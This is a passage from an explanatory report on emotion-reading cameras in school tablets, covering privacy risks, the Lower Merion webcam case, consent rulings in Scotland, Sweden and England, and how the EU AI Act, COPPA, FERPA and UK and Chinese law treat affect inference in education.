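The study also illustrates what federated learning leaves exposed. The pictures stay on the student's device, but a sample instructor screen shows a detected emotion, such as anxiety, and a confidence score beside a student's forum post. The researchers describe the student as anonymous, but in a small class a teacher can often tell who wrote a post. They also promise to delete a student's data if she withdraws, but deleting her files doesn't remove her earlier updates from the shared model.

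| Risk | Processing on the tablet | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff watch the video | Removed, if no pictures leave the tablet | Removed for training, on the same condition |
| A thief steals a central store of faces | Removed, on the same condition | Removed for training, on the same condition |
| Somebody works out a child's data from model updates | Absent, because there are no updates | Remains, though noise and cryptography reduce it |
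| The software infers the wrong feeling | Remains | Remains |
| A teacher or school misuses the inferred state | Remains, if the state leaves the tablet | Remains, if the state leaves the tablet |
| The child feels watched | Remains | Remains |

### School tablets at home

A pupil who takes a tablet home brings its camera into kitchens and bedrooms. If her brother leans over to look at the screen, the app may measure his face and log the result under her name. He has no account and may not know the app exists. In the classroom, a boy whose parents refused to let him take part can still appear on his neighbour's camera.

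Home recordings are also easier to misunderstand. If a girl is upset by an argument in the next room, the log may record her as frustrated with fractions. The time of the entry also shows that she was still working at eleven at night.

The school or a contractor normally uses *device management* software to control which apps run on the tablet and when they update. Pupils usually can't remove these apps. The school can also use the software to protect pupils, for instance by disabling the camera outside lessons.

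Once a log exists, people can find new uses for it. A head teacher investigating a fight might check who had seemed angry that morning. A list of pupils who struggled with algebra before an exam would be very useful to a company that sells revision courses. Andrejevic and Selwyn describe shopping centres that used cameras to infer visitors' moods, and businesses that were starting to link camera data to purchases. They also expect automatic collection to produce more data than staff can go through, leading schools to automate the analysis and then the decisions. Hurkadli and Stewart, in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, argue that US policy has not kept up with surveillance in classrooms.

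### The Lower Merion case

In the best-known precedent involving school-issued devices, a district collected webcam images from students' laptops, though not to read emotions. For the 2009–10 school year, the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave each of its roughly 2,300 high school students a MacBook to use at school and at home. The device management software included TheftTrack, a feature for finding missing laptops. When staff switched it on for a laptop, it normally took a webcam picture and a screenshot every 15 minutes, sent them to the district's server and erased the copies on the laptop.

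The district didn't tell students or parents about this. A student intern in its IT department had found out in August 2008 and urged the district to warn families before handing out the laptops. The director of technology replied that staff would never monitor students at home. Some students later noticed the green light beside their webcam flickering on, which school officials reportedly blamed on a technical glitch.

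In February 2010 the family of Blake Robbins, a 15-year-old student, sued the district over pictures the webcam had taken of him at home. The district hired a law firm, Ballard Spahr (2010), to investigate. According to eWeek's *Lower Merion Lacked Proper Policies in Webcam Case, Report Says*, the firm found 30,564 webcam photographs and 27,428 screenshots in the district's systems, but no evidence that staff had used the feature to spy on students. Other accounts put the total at more than 66,000 images. The firm could count only the images that remained, because staff had periodically deleted others from the server to make the software run better, not to protect students.

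In *'Overzealous and Questionable' Use of Technology in Laptop Spying Case*, Schaffhauser (2010) reports the firm's conclusion that nobody had acted manipulatively, but that the tracking should have stopped much sooner. The firm couldn't establish a reason for some of the activations, and it recommended a ban on switching on students' webcams remotely (Education Week, 2010). The district had chosen and paid the investigators, so their more favorable findings call for some caution. However, federal and local prosecutors also closed their inquiry without charges because they found no proof of criminal intent. In October 2010 the district paid $610,000 to settle this lawsuit and one from a second student, whose laptop had sent more than 1,000 images in two months.

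Even if the investigators were right about everyone's motives, a feature meant for stolen laptops still photographed teenagers in their bedrooms. This required only software that could take the pictures, staff who forgot to switch it off and families who didn't know about it. A tablet app that reads emotions works much faster than TheftTrack. At 30 pictures a second, it would take about 17 minutes to analyse as many pictures as the investigators found. A well-designed app would save none of them, but families have no easy way to check whether pictures are being saved.

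### "Teachers already watch pupils"

Besides leaks and mistakes, critics of surveillance object that children are still working out who they are, and that part of this is being bored, sulky or upset without having to explain it to anybody. Andrejevic and Selwyn, who write mainly about face recognition, argue that keeping a low profile is a legitimate way for some pupils to get through school. Pupils can decide what to post online, but many can't hide their faces from a classroom camera because their schools don't allow face coverings.

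The MIT Press Reader's *Privacy and Paternalism* argues that children learn to be trustworthy partly because adults trust them, and that surveillance can weaken trust on both sides even when it uncovers nothing wrong. It can also hinder friendships, which depend on some privacy from adults. Citron (2024), in *The Surveilled Student*, argues that constant monitoring discourages children from expressing unusual ideas, especially disabled and LGBTQ+ students who fear being judged, and makes Black and Hispanic students more likely to be suspended for minor offences. Citron's examples are systems that promise to detect suicidal thoughts, threats and bullying. Whether emotion-reading tablets have the same effects is an open question, but a pupil who expects the camera to flag a bad mood has a similar reason to hide it.

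One could reply that teachers already watch pupils' faces all day, and parents would complain if they didn't. A good teacher notices that a boy has been miserable since Monday and asks him what is wrong. Teachers also write reports, keep notes on behaviour and have prejudices. A camera might at least record the quiet child at the back, whom a teacher may overlook.

This reply is persuasive against the idea that nobody should observe a child's feelings at school, but it is a much weaker defence of continuous recording. A teacher who divided a 45-minute lesson evenly among 30 pupils would watch each of them for a minute and a half, while tablet cameras can record each of them for the whole lesson. Pupils can usually see when a teacher is looking at them, and they know roughly what she is thinking about, but they can't tell what the camera has picked up.

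Teachers also forget most of what they see, so a child who had a terrible autumn has a chance to start again in January. A log keeps its entries from that autumn, and people who have never met her can search them, compare her with her classmates and draw conclusions without asking her. The teacher's own notes can follow her too, but there are far fewer of them, and someone judged each one worth writing down.

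A tutoring program that runs entirely on the tablet, offers a hint and immediately deletes the data that prompted it is much closer to a teacher's glance. It largely avoids the objection about lasting records but not the one about being watched, because a camera still points at the student's face for the whole lesson, and she has to trust what she is told about what it keeps.

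## Whether pupils and parents can consent

Schools that want to point tablet cameras at pupils often ask for consent, typically with a form sent home. A signature on that form isn't necessarily consent in law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept nearly unchanged after leaving the EU, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

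A school doesn't always need consent. It is one of six grounds on which an organisation can lawfully use personal data, and schools usually keep ordinary registers on another, because they are carrying out a task in the public interest. Article 9 requires a further justification for sensitive data, such as explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a). That means a clear statement, written or spoken, that names the sensitive data. Biometric data counts as sensitive if the purpose is to identify a person uniquely, so face recognition is covered. Affect inference often isn't, because the software estimates the feelings of a child who has already logged in. (A log that suggests depression might still count as health data, which is also sensitive.)

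The GDPR can require less of a school that infers a pupil's emotions all morning than of one that identifies her by her face at the lunch till. The EU separately bans most emotion inference in schools, even with consent.

### A consent form for a maths lesson

The girl adding fractions might bring home a form with one sentence for a parent to sign: "I agree to the use of AI to support my child's learning." The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, criticised a rather similar form in detail in a letter to a Scottish council. *North Ayrshire Council's use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools* concerns nine schools that introduced face recognition for lunch payments in September 2021, affecting 2,569 pupils. The council paused the system within seven weeks and deleted the facial data.

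Consent has to be specific. The North Ayrshire form was an agreement to "participate in the use of facial recognition systems within the school", which could have covered far more than lunch. The girl's form is just as vague. A parent might accept hints on the tablet but refuse a live display for the teacher, a stored record or the use of her daughter's video to train the company's software. The school should ask about each separately.

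Consent also has to be informed. The North Ayrshire forms named the school instead of the council, which was legally responsible for the data, and mentioned "AES 256", a type of encryption that few parents will have heard of. The council told families that it would keep data "for as long as necessary". In its risk assessment, it set this period at five years after a pupil left school or until the pupil's 23rd birthday, whichever was later. The council conceded that it had no justification for keeping the data after pupils left.

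A parent deciding whether to consent would need to understand where the images and inferences go and how often the inferences are wrong. Few parents who read on a form that an app "detects boredom" will guess that only about 6% of the boredom alerts in the Physics Playground study matched the observer's label. The school would also have to explain this to a ten-year-old, since the ICO expects information for children to be in words they can easily understand.

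Whether consent is freely given depends partly on what happens to people who refuse. North Ayrshire told families that face recognition "will be used" for all secondary pupils who wanted school meals or snacks. A Q&A mentioned an alternative but didn't explain how it would work, and the ICO thought people might have felt compelled to agree. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, consent is also less likely to count as freely given if a service requires permission to use data it doesn't need. A clear example would be a maths app that works without a camera but won't open until a parent agrees to the camera's use.

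The girl should be able to withdraw easily if the app has a camera switch that she can use without asking anybody. Undoing past use of her data is harder, since deleting her clips doesn't reverse any training that used them. The app may also change after her parents sign. A report for the Council of Europe recommends barring companies from significantly changing an app's terms unless they inform schools, children and parents again and give them the chance to stop.

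### What a pupil who refuses does instead

Schools can offer an alternative to cameras more easily at lunch than in lessons. The ICO's *Case study*, guidance based on North Ayrshire, suggests swipe cards, PINs or cash for pupils who refuse face recognition, and these pupils must not have to wait longer or pay more. In a maths lesson, the nearest equivalent is the same app with the camera off. A pupil who objected to the camera would then keep the exercises, the marking and any hints that depend on her answers. She would lose all of these if the school gave her a worksheet instead.

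A pupil who chooses the camera-off version is at a disadvantage if responses to pupils' faces improve learning, and if they don't, the school has little reason to film anyone. A company therefore can't easily tell schools that its camera makes a big difference while assuring parents that their children will miss nothing without it. On present evidence the disadvantage would be small, and an "I'm stuck" button might remove most of it.

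Refusing can also make a child conspicuous. Suppose 95% of parents agree, an invented but generous rate. The chance that all 30 pupils in a class have permission is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so about four classes in five would have at least one pupil without it, and usually only one to three. On a live display, their tiles would be the ones with no emotion symbol. The teacher would know which families had refused, and classmates might notice whose camera light was off. Keeping every camera off until a pupil switches it on would help, as would a display that never shows emotions beside names.

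### Skellefteå

A Swedish case shows that a real alternative may not be enough to make consent valid. In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, ruled on a face recognition trial at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared the pictures with facial images the school had already registered. The school board wanted to save time on taking the register, which it estimated took ten minutes of every lesson. It estimated that face recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

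The board had taken several precautions that a careful developer of tutoring software might copy. It informed the pupils' guardians and obtained their explicit consent. Teachers took the register as usual for anyone who opted out, and participants could withdraw at any time. The data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cabinet.

Datainspektionen still found the consent invalid. It relied on Recital 43, an explanatory passage of the GDPR, which says consent shouldn't count when there is a clear imbalance between a person and the organisation using their data, especially a public authority. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student funding and education, and so for their chances of a job or further study. Datainspektionen accepted that consent could be suitable for some things, such as school photographs. But it considered the imbalance too great for attendance checks, because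 schools have a legal duty to carry them out and the results matter a great deal to pupils.

The board had broken other rules too. It could have taken the register less intrusively, and it hadn't properly assessed the risks or consulted Datainspektionen (now IMY) beforehand. The GDPR has no exemption for trials. Datainspektionen fined the board 200,000 kronor, or about €20,000 according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. The authority counted the trial's short duration and the small number of pupils in the board's favour.

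The board appealed with support from the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions, which argued that people need to test digital technologies to learn about them and find their limits (Computer Weekly, *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone*). That is a fair point, since nobody can find out whether a classroom tool works without trying it in a classroom. But Persson (2019), in *Children's Data Protection in Education Systems*, objects to live product trials on children in compulsory state education if the manufacturer benefits most. The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected the appeal because the consent could not be considered voluntary (MLex, *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school*, 2021).

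The reasoning about power applies almost unchanged to affect inference, because pupils depend on the school just as much when it uses cameras to look for boredom. A live display of pupils' emotions is arguably closer to an attendance register than to a school photograph, since the teacher who sees it may also give the marks. The finding that the board used sensitive data unlawfully applies less directly, because it rested on the software identifying the pupils. The objection that the school had less intrusive methods probably applies with more force, because schools must record attendance, which has a right answer, but have no such duty to record how bored each pupil looks.

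### Chelmer Valley

Chelmer Valley High School, in the English county of Essex, has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18. Pupils had paid for lunch with their fingerprints since 2016, and in March 2023 the school switched to face recognition. The ICO's *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (2024) reports that parents received a letter with a slip to return if they did *not* want their child to take part. Until November 2023, the school assumed that parents who did not return the slip had consented, which would include any who had not seen the letter.

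Consent requires a positive action, so the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) found that the school's opt-out was not valid consent. Most of the pupils were also old enough to decide for themselves, and by asking only their parents, the school denied them that choice.

The ICO formally reprimanded the school only for failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it started using the technology. This is a written analysis of the risks and of whether the technology is necessary. The ICO focused on this failure because a proper assessment would have given the school the chance to avoid its later mistakes. The school also hadn't consulted parents, pupils or its own data protection officer. The ICO didn't fine the school, which had completed the assessment and asked pupils to opt in by the time of the reprimand.

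A school that relies on consent to infer pupils' emotions can't assume that consent has been given. If the software doesn't identify anybody, the school might argue that it is carrying out a public task and doesn't need to ask for consent. It would then have to show that measuring pupils' faces is necessary for teaching them. That looks difficult, given that the ICO thinks face recognition is unlikely to be necessary for serving lunch. The school would probably still need an impact assessment, since it would be monitoring children with a new technology.

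### Who decides

| Rule | Who can agree | If the child refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | The child, if she understands the decision; otherwise a parent | If she is able to decide for herself, a parent's signature can't replace her consent |
| Protection of Freedoms Act (England and Wales, under 18) | One parent, in writing, as long as no parent objects | The school must not use the data, whatever her parents want |
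| COPPA (United States, under 13) | A parent, or in some cases the school | The rule gives her no veto |

Scottish law presumes that children aged 12 or over understand enough to consent, unless somebody shows otherwise. As an extra safeguard, North Ayrshire Council asked the parents of all pupils aged 11 to 14 for consent. The ICO objected that the council would have to show, for each pupil over 12, that the child couldn't decide.

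Children in England and Wales have a stronger right under the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*. Before a school uses a child's biometric information, it must notify each parent and get written consent from at least one. The child can refuse at any time, and the school must then offer a reasonable alternative. The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2022) states that this right has no lower age limit. The refusal doesn't have to be in writing, so a five-year-old can refuse by shaking her head, even if both parents have consented.

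A six-year-old can use the act's veto to refuse face recognition at the lunch till, but the veto probably doesn't cover software that infers from her face that she is bored. The act counts information as biometric only if it can establish or verify somebody's identity and the person collecting it intends it for a system that recognises people. Detailed facial measurements may meet the first condition, but an app that only infers emotions doesn't meet the second, because nobody intends it to recognise the child. If the app also used face recognition, for instance to tell apart two children who share a tablet, the act would apply to that part.

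### COPPA and the school's signature

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) sets the main consent rule for younger children. An online service for children under 13 must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child. It also can't require a child to provide more information than is reasonably necessary to take part. The act doesn't cover teenagers, although KRDO reports that a bill called COPPA 2.0 would.

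The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) expanded the definition of personal information to include any biometric identifier that "can be used" to recognise an individual automatically or semi-automatically, such as a faceprint. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the rule's changes. Companies had asked the Commission to cover only identifiers that they actually use for recognition, and some wanted an exception for data that they delete promptly, but the Commission rejected both requests. It did drop its own proposal to include all "data derived from" a child's face, because some of that data can't currently identify anyone.

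A tablet's brow and mouth scores therefore count as a biometric identifier only if they could be used to recognise the child. Research suggests that people can be identified from their facial movements, but nobody has settled whether a school tablet's scores would be enough. An emotion-reading app may need a parent's consent even if they are not. A video of a child is personal information, and so is anything that a company collects online from a child and combines with an identifier such as her name. The Commission excluded inferences drawn from sources other than the child, so the rule still seems to cover inferences from her own face. An app that processes everything on the tablet and sends nothing might fall outside it. Several companies and groups made this argument about photographs that a device turns into cartoon avatars, saying that the service never collects the photograph online.

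The Commission had also proposed adding an exception to the rule that would let schools consent in place of parents. K-12 Dive reports that the exception would have covered school purposes and excluded commercial use. The Commission left it out because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on student records, which might have conflicted with it. Older guidance that remains in force already lets schools consent on parents' behalf under certain conditions, as Crowell & Moring's *Revised COPPA FAQs Clarify When Schools May Consent to Student Data Collection* (2014) explains. PIPC's *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* calls the Commission's reason "a flimsy excuse" that leaves schools and parents uncertain.

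Letting schools sign for parents has practical advantages. A teacher with 30 pupils and 12 apps would otherwise have to collect 360 forms, and many parents have no time to study the risks of each app. This arrangement is reasonable for a spelling program, but for a camera that reads emotions, it leaves the decision to the school that wants to use the camera.

### Assent, and what families accept

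*Assent* is the agreement of a child who can't legally make the decision alone. A mother can consent on behalf of her six-year-old but can't assent for her. Somebody has to explain the camera in words the child understands, ask whether she minds, and accept a refusal, even if she gives it by covering the lens with her thumb. If the teacher asks the whole class with the tablets already on the desks, most children will probably do as they are told.

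The trials that describe their consent procedures handled consent differently. In Skellefteå, guardians gave permission and pupils could drop out. Students in the Ecuadorian Moodle study could also withdraw, but as adults they could consent for themselves. The pupils whom Caixin Global interviewed in China can hardly have assented, since almost none of them knew why the school had sampled their faces.

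There is little direct evidence on whether parents and pupils would accept emotion-reading tablets. *She's a child, my decision*, a small 2017 interview study from North-East England, looked at privacy more generally. Many of the parents felt that protecting their children's privacy was mainly their own job, but they often let schools use their children's information without first asking the children, even those able to give an opinion. Many schools also considered parents the right people to ask. A signed consent form may therefore be no evidence of what the pupil thinks.

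Persson argues that children do care about privacy, and cites evidence that they worry about data getting into "the wrong hands". In the closest thing to a survey on affect inference, UK pupils aged 11 and 12 rated their trust in a system that would monitor their engagement at 6.7 out of 10. That is fairly high, but they had just taken part in a project about such a system, and pupils who trust it may not agree to its use in every maths lesson.

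### Can consent in a school be meaningful?

Privacy International argues in *Consent in Schools*, published on 2 December 2026, that consent is far harder to obtain properly in a school than elsewhere. Most countries require children to attend school, and parents who keep them at home may face prosecution. A family that objects to a technology could try to change schools, but there may be no other school nearby, or the same authority may run it and use the same technology there. Another school may charge fees or lack support for a disabled child. Home schooling takes time, money and skill that many parents don't have. Privacy International concludes that the family may have no option but to send the child to the school that uses the technology.

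This is convincing if a pupil can avoid the camera only by leaving the school. It is weaker if she can stay in the same lesson with the camera off, which is closer to the ICO's position. The ICO found that North Ayrshire had probably failed to obtain valid consent, but it still considered consent the right legal basis for face recognition at lunch. Its guidance accepts consent from a pupil or parent as long as those who refuse get a genuine alternative and suffer no detriment. (The ICO is reviewing that guidance because of a new data law passed in 2025.)

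Skellefteå offered an alternative and the Swedish regulator still ruled against it, so the British and Swedish regulators seem to disagree. Part of the difference may come from what the cameras were for. Recognising a pupil at a till only lets her pay, but using the cameras to take the register can get her into trouble.

Whether families can freely consent to emotion reading on a tablet probably depends on who sees the inferred emotion. If the app uses the reading to offer the pupil a hint and then immediately deletes it, a family that chooses the app over an equally good version without the camera may well have consented freely. If the teacher sees the reading or the school stores it, the people asking for permission will also judge the child. Parents might then agree to avoid seeming difficult, and rewording the consent form can't remove that pressure.

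Even freely given consent doesn't justify a system that collects more than it needs. Mobilio's *When the Kids Aren't Alright* describes a plan to use face recognition at the entrances of two French high schools. The students had consented, but the French data protection authority ruled against the plan because badges would have served the same purpose less intrusively. Mobilio considers cameras that assess engagement even harder to justify, since a school could employ more educators instead.

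## Which uses the law forbids or restricts

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned most emotion inference in schools since 2 February 2025. A school there can't lawfully run a tablet app that alerts the teacher to bored pupils, even with signed consent. The United States, the United Kingdom and China mainly regulate pupils' data instead, and their strictest rules on faces concern identifying people rather than inferring what they feel.

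### Article 5(1)(f), element by element

The article bans supplying or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The fullest guide to its meaning is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Under the guidelines, regulators should interpret the Act's bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines, but interpret the word "emotions" broadly.

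A company breaks the ban by supplying such a system in the EU, even free of charge, and a school breaks it by using one. Use includes misuse, so a school is still responsible if it switches on emotion inference that the company's terms forbid in classrooms. The same applies to general image-and-language models. A teacher who uploads a pupil's photograph and asks whether the pupil looks confused may put the school in breach, and the European Commission expects the model's supplier to act if it learns of such use.

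The ban applies only to systems that infer emotions. The Commission considers it a breach either to match an expression with an emotion programmed in advance, as MathSpring does, or to infer the emotion with a model that learned from examples, as RoboTutor's detector does. A system may detect a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy. Apple's score for a raised mouth corner is therefore lawful in a classroom, but an app that turns the score into "delighted" is not. The Act's list of emotions includes neither boredom nor confusion, but the list is only illustrative, and the Commission counts inferring students' interest and attention as a breach.

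The inference must also rest on *biometric data*, which the Act defines as data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under the GDPR, such data must also make it possible to identify the person, but the Commission says this condition doesn't apply here. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, objects that the Act requires the term to be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the narrower definition, an app that estimates feelings but can't recognise anyone would escape the ban. The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail, because the narrower one would exempt many of the systems that the article describes.

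The ban covers inferring emotions from how a student types, because typing rhythm is biometric, but not from what she writes. Activity logs fall somewhere in between. A record of how often a student restarted a level seems closer to her written answers than to her typing rhythm, so a school can probably use it to estimate boredom. Data protection law would still apply.

*Education institutions* include public and private ones at every level, from schools to vocational training, whether they teach in person or online. The ban also protects applicants during admissions.

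The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. Monitoring pupils' general wellbeing or motivation doesn't count as medical, and neither does a system meant to detect depression or burnout. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. The Commission would let an employer detect boredom in somebody operating dangerous machinery, provided the employer uses the data for nothing else. A vocational school could perhaps make the same argument for monitoring a pupil who is using a circular saw, but not for monitoring pupils in a maths lesson.

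### The Commission's education examples

| What the institution does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Requires students to use a language app that infers emotions | Yes |
| Infers applicants' emotions during admission tests | Yes |
| Infers the emotions of both teachers and students | Yes |
| Tracks students' eyes in an online exam to detect cheating | No, unless the system also detects emotions such as anxiety |
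| Detects students talking to each other during an online lecture | No, unless the system also detects emotions |
| Uses emotion inference in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers | No, if the results can't affect the trainee's evaluation or certificate |

The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. In the exam and lecture examples, the Commission accepts the system's main function but applies the ban if emotion inference is added, which seems to resolve the question for schools. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports that the Commission's guidance on AI for teachers repeats the ban.

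### Five uses of a tablet

The ban applies most clearly to an alert that tells the teacher a student is bored, because it infers an emotion from a face in a school. The ban would still apply if the system were more accurate or processed the pictures on the tablet.

Tutoring software that reacts to a pupil's frustration is probably illegal too, even if it only offers a hint and nobody else sees the result. The Commission's exception for learning purposes concerns role-play, where practising expressions is part of the lesson. Kupiec's *Teaching without emotions* gives some support to companies that might argue their software serves learning rather than control. It interprets the ban as covering only inferences that can affect a learner's legal or factual situation, which leaves out uses purely for teaching. But software that gives a pupil an easier problem because she looks frustrated changes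 what she is taught, which seems enough to affect her situation.

A developer could try to avoid the ban by predicting behaviour instead of feelings. Boote's team used children's faces to predict whether they would abandon an activity, and Joshi used students' faces to predict whether they would solve a problem. The first prediction might count as inferring an intention, which the Act includes in its definition of emotion recognition but doesn't mention in the ban. The Commission and the Dutch data protection regulator interpret the ban as covering intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum finds this unclear. The second prediction is harder to fit under the ban.

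Gaze tracking is lawful under the AI Act if the app reports only where the student is looking. It is less clear whether the app may convert "looked away for 20 seconds" into "not interested". The eye-tracking example suggests that the first output is allowed, but the example about interest and attention suggests that the second isn't. A European version of Nanjing University's heads-up rate would be a borderline case. Counting raised heads only measures posture, but labelling the result "attention" on a dashboard would be an inference about the students' minds.

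The ban does not cover fatigue warnings, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states. However, a yawn can come from tiredness or boredom, and a program trained on pupils whom observers called bored is not a fatigue detector, even if the company labels its output "fatigue". The European Commission rejects a similar relabelling, in which an angry person is described as having an angry "attitude". A school would have a stronger legal case if the software measured slow eyelid closure and its developer had tested it against actual lack of sleep.

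A research trial may be lawful, depending on how it works. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption doesn't cover real-world conditions, and the Act's special procedure for real-world tests leaves the Article 5 bans in place. A company therefore couldn't test its boredom alert in ordinary lessons to see whether schools might buy it. University researchers who record pupils and analyse the videos later, with software made only for the study, have a much better case for the research exemption. A university version of Intel's Turkish trial, in which the teacher acted on live results, would be harder to judge because the software might exist only for research but would work like any other classroom system for the pupils.

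Weak detectors are best suited to producing an anonymous class average for each minute of a lesson. The Commission says that a system measuring the general noise and mood at an event doesn't infer the emotions of a specific person. But software that scores 25 faces and then averages the scores has inferred the emotions of 25 people. Deleting the individual scores would protect the pupils' privacy but probably wouldn't make the system lawful.

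### Homework and private study

A parent who buys a child an emotion-reading maths app to use at home doesn't break the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education. The Act's obligations for users don't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, and the European Commission says that someone may use such an app to learn a language outside an education institution. If a school requires the app for homework, the ban applies even when the student uses it at home.

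The answer is less certain if the school only recommends the app or installs it on pupils' tablets as an option. Use of the app would be hard to describe as private study if the school manages it and the teacher receives the results, but easier to defend if a family chose it from a list and it sends the school nothing.

Private tutoring companies are another uncertain case. The Commission writes that education institutions are normally accredited or approved by national authorities and may award certificates, which suggests that an unaccredited company might fall outside the ban. Kupiec thinks the answer depends on whether the institution has authority over its learners. A child whose parents pay for a weekly online lesson can quit much more easily than a pupil can leave school, but she may not feel able to refuse what the tutor asks.

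Even where home use is lawful, the Act classes the app as *high-risk*. Its maker will have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data and make human oversight possible.

### The 2026 amendments, fines and enforcement

In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act but left Article 5(1)(f) unchanged. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

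Boredom alerts remain illegal during the delay. The delay affects emotion-reading systems that are still lawful, such as apps for home use and aids that qualify for the medical exception. Families may therefore buy such an app in 2027 before its maker has to meet the new requirements. An app already on the market when the requirements take effect will normally have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

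According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), businesses that use emotion recognition must already inform the people exposed to it. Informing them doesn't make a banned use lawful.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Each member state decides whether to fine public bodies, and how heavily, so a state school could be fined in one country and only ordered to stop in another for the same practice.

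Enforcement has begun slowly. In a 2026 report, the European Commission said that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans took effect, and that countries were still designating the responsible authorities. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing and other fields (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Anyone can complain to the national authority, including a parent who notices an emotion symbol on a school tablet.

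Regulators could act against emotion inference even before the AI Act. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. It stressed that employees are in a weak position relative to their employer. A similar argument would apply to pupils.

### The United States

The main federal law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to see their child's records and ask for corrections, and it limits whom the school can share them with, but it doesn't ban any kind of camera or inference. The parents' rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

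A log of inferred emotions that a school or its supplier keeps under a pupil's name would probably be an education record under FERPA. If the tutor offers a hint and deletes the inference, there is no record for FERPA to protect. FERPA also lets a school share records with a company without parental consent if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the company uses the data. It can help a family see and dispute a term's worth of "disengaged" entries, but it can't prevent the school from collecting them.

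COPPA doesn't ban emotion inference either. State laws go further, but many of them define biometric data by its ability to identify people:

| State | What the law does | Does it reach affect inference? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Bans face recognition in schools | Probably not, if the software identifies nobody |
| Florida | Bans schools from collecting pupils' biometric information | Uncertain; the definition mentions scans of facial geometry but also identification |
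| Illinois (schools) | Requires a parent's written permission before a school district collects biometric information | Probably not, since the data must come from an identification process |
| Illinois (companies) | Requires private companies to obtain written consent before scanning face geometry | Uncertain, and suppliers to public schools may be exempt |

In September 2023, New York State's education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using face recognition. The state law behind the ban defines the technology as a tool that helps to identify or verify a person by analysing the face. Software that only estimates whether a pupil is bored, after she has already logged in, does neither, so New York schools may be able to use it even though they can't use face recognition to take attendance. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers pupils' boredom from their faces, but leaves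 the use of face recognition for attendance mainly to data protection law.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which applies to companies, is unusually powerful because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator. How far it covers emotion software depends on whether a "scan of face geometry" must be able to identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in a case against Meta that it must. A supplier could cite that ruling to defend an app that stores only brow and mouth scores, but it would have to answer research showing that facial movements can identify people.

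Other state laws restrict what companies do with pupils' data once they have it. California, for example, bars companies that run online services for schools from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. This would stop a supplier from selling a list of students frustrated by algebra to a tutoring company, but not from making the list for the school.

### The United Kingdom and China

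The UK left the EU before the AI Act and has not copied its ban. A school that wants to infer emotions has to satisfy general data protection law. In October 2022 the data protection regulator, the ICO, warned organisations about "emotion analysis" technologies, including those that track gaze or facial movements. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that these might not work yet, "or indeed ever", and that the ICO had not seen any that met data protection requirements. The ICO was particularly concerned about discrimination and threatened to investigate organisations that put vulnerable people at risk.

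A warning is weaker than a ban because a company can still argue that its product is the exception. The ICO's later guidance on biometric data, from February 2024, is mainly about recognising people, so it is less useful to schools on emotions. Its code for children's online services is more useful where it applies. Under the code, services should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and an app that builds a record of a child's moods is clearly profiling her.

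Chinese law restricts this data more tightly than the reported classroom practice might suggest. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. An organisation may use it only with a parent's consent, for a specific purpose and where there is a real need. This covers an inference that an eight-year-old is bored, even if the software does not identify anyone. From age 14, a pupil's personal information is no longer automatically sensitive, but her biometric data still is.

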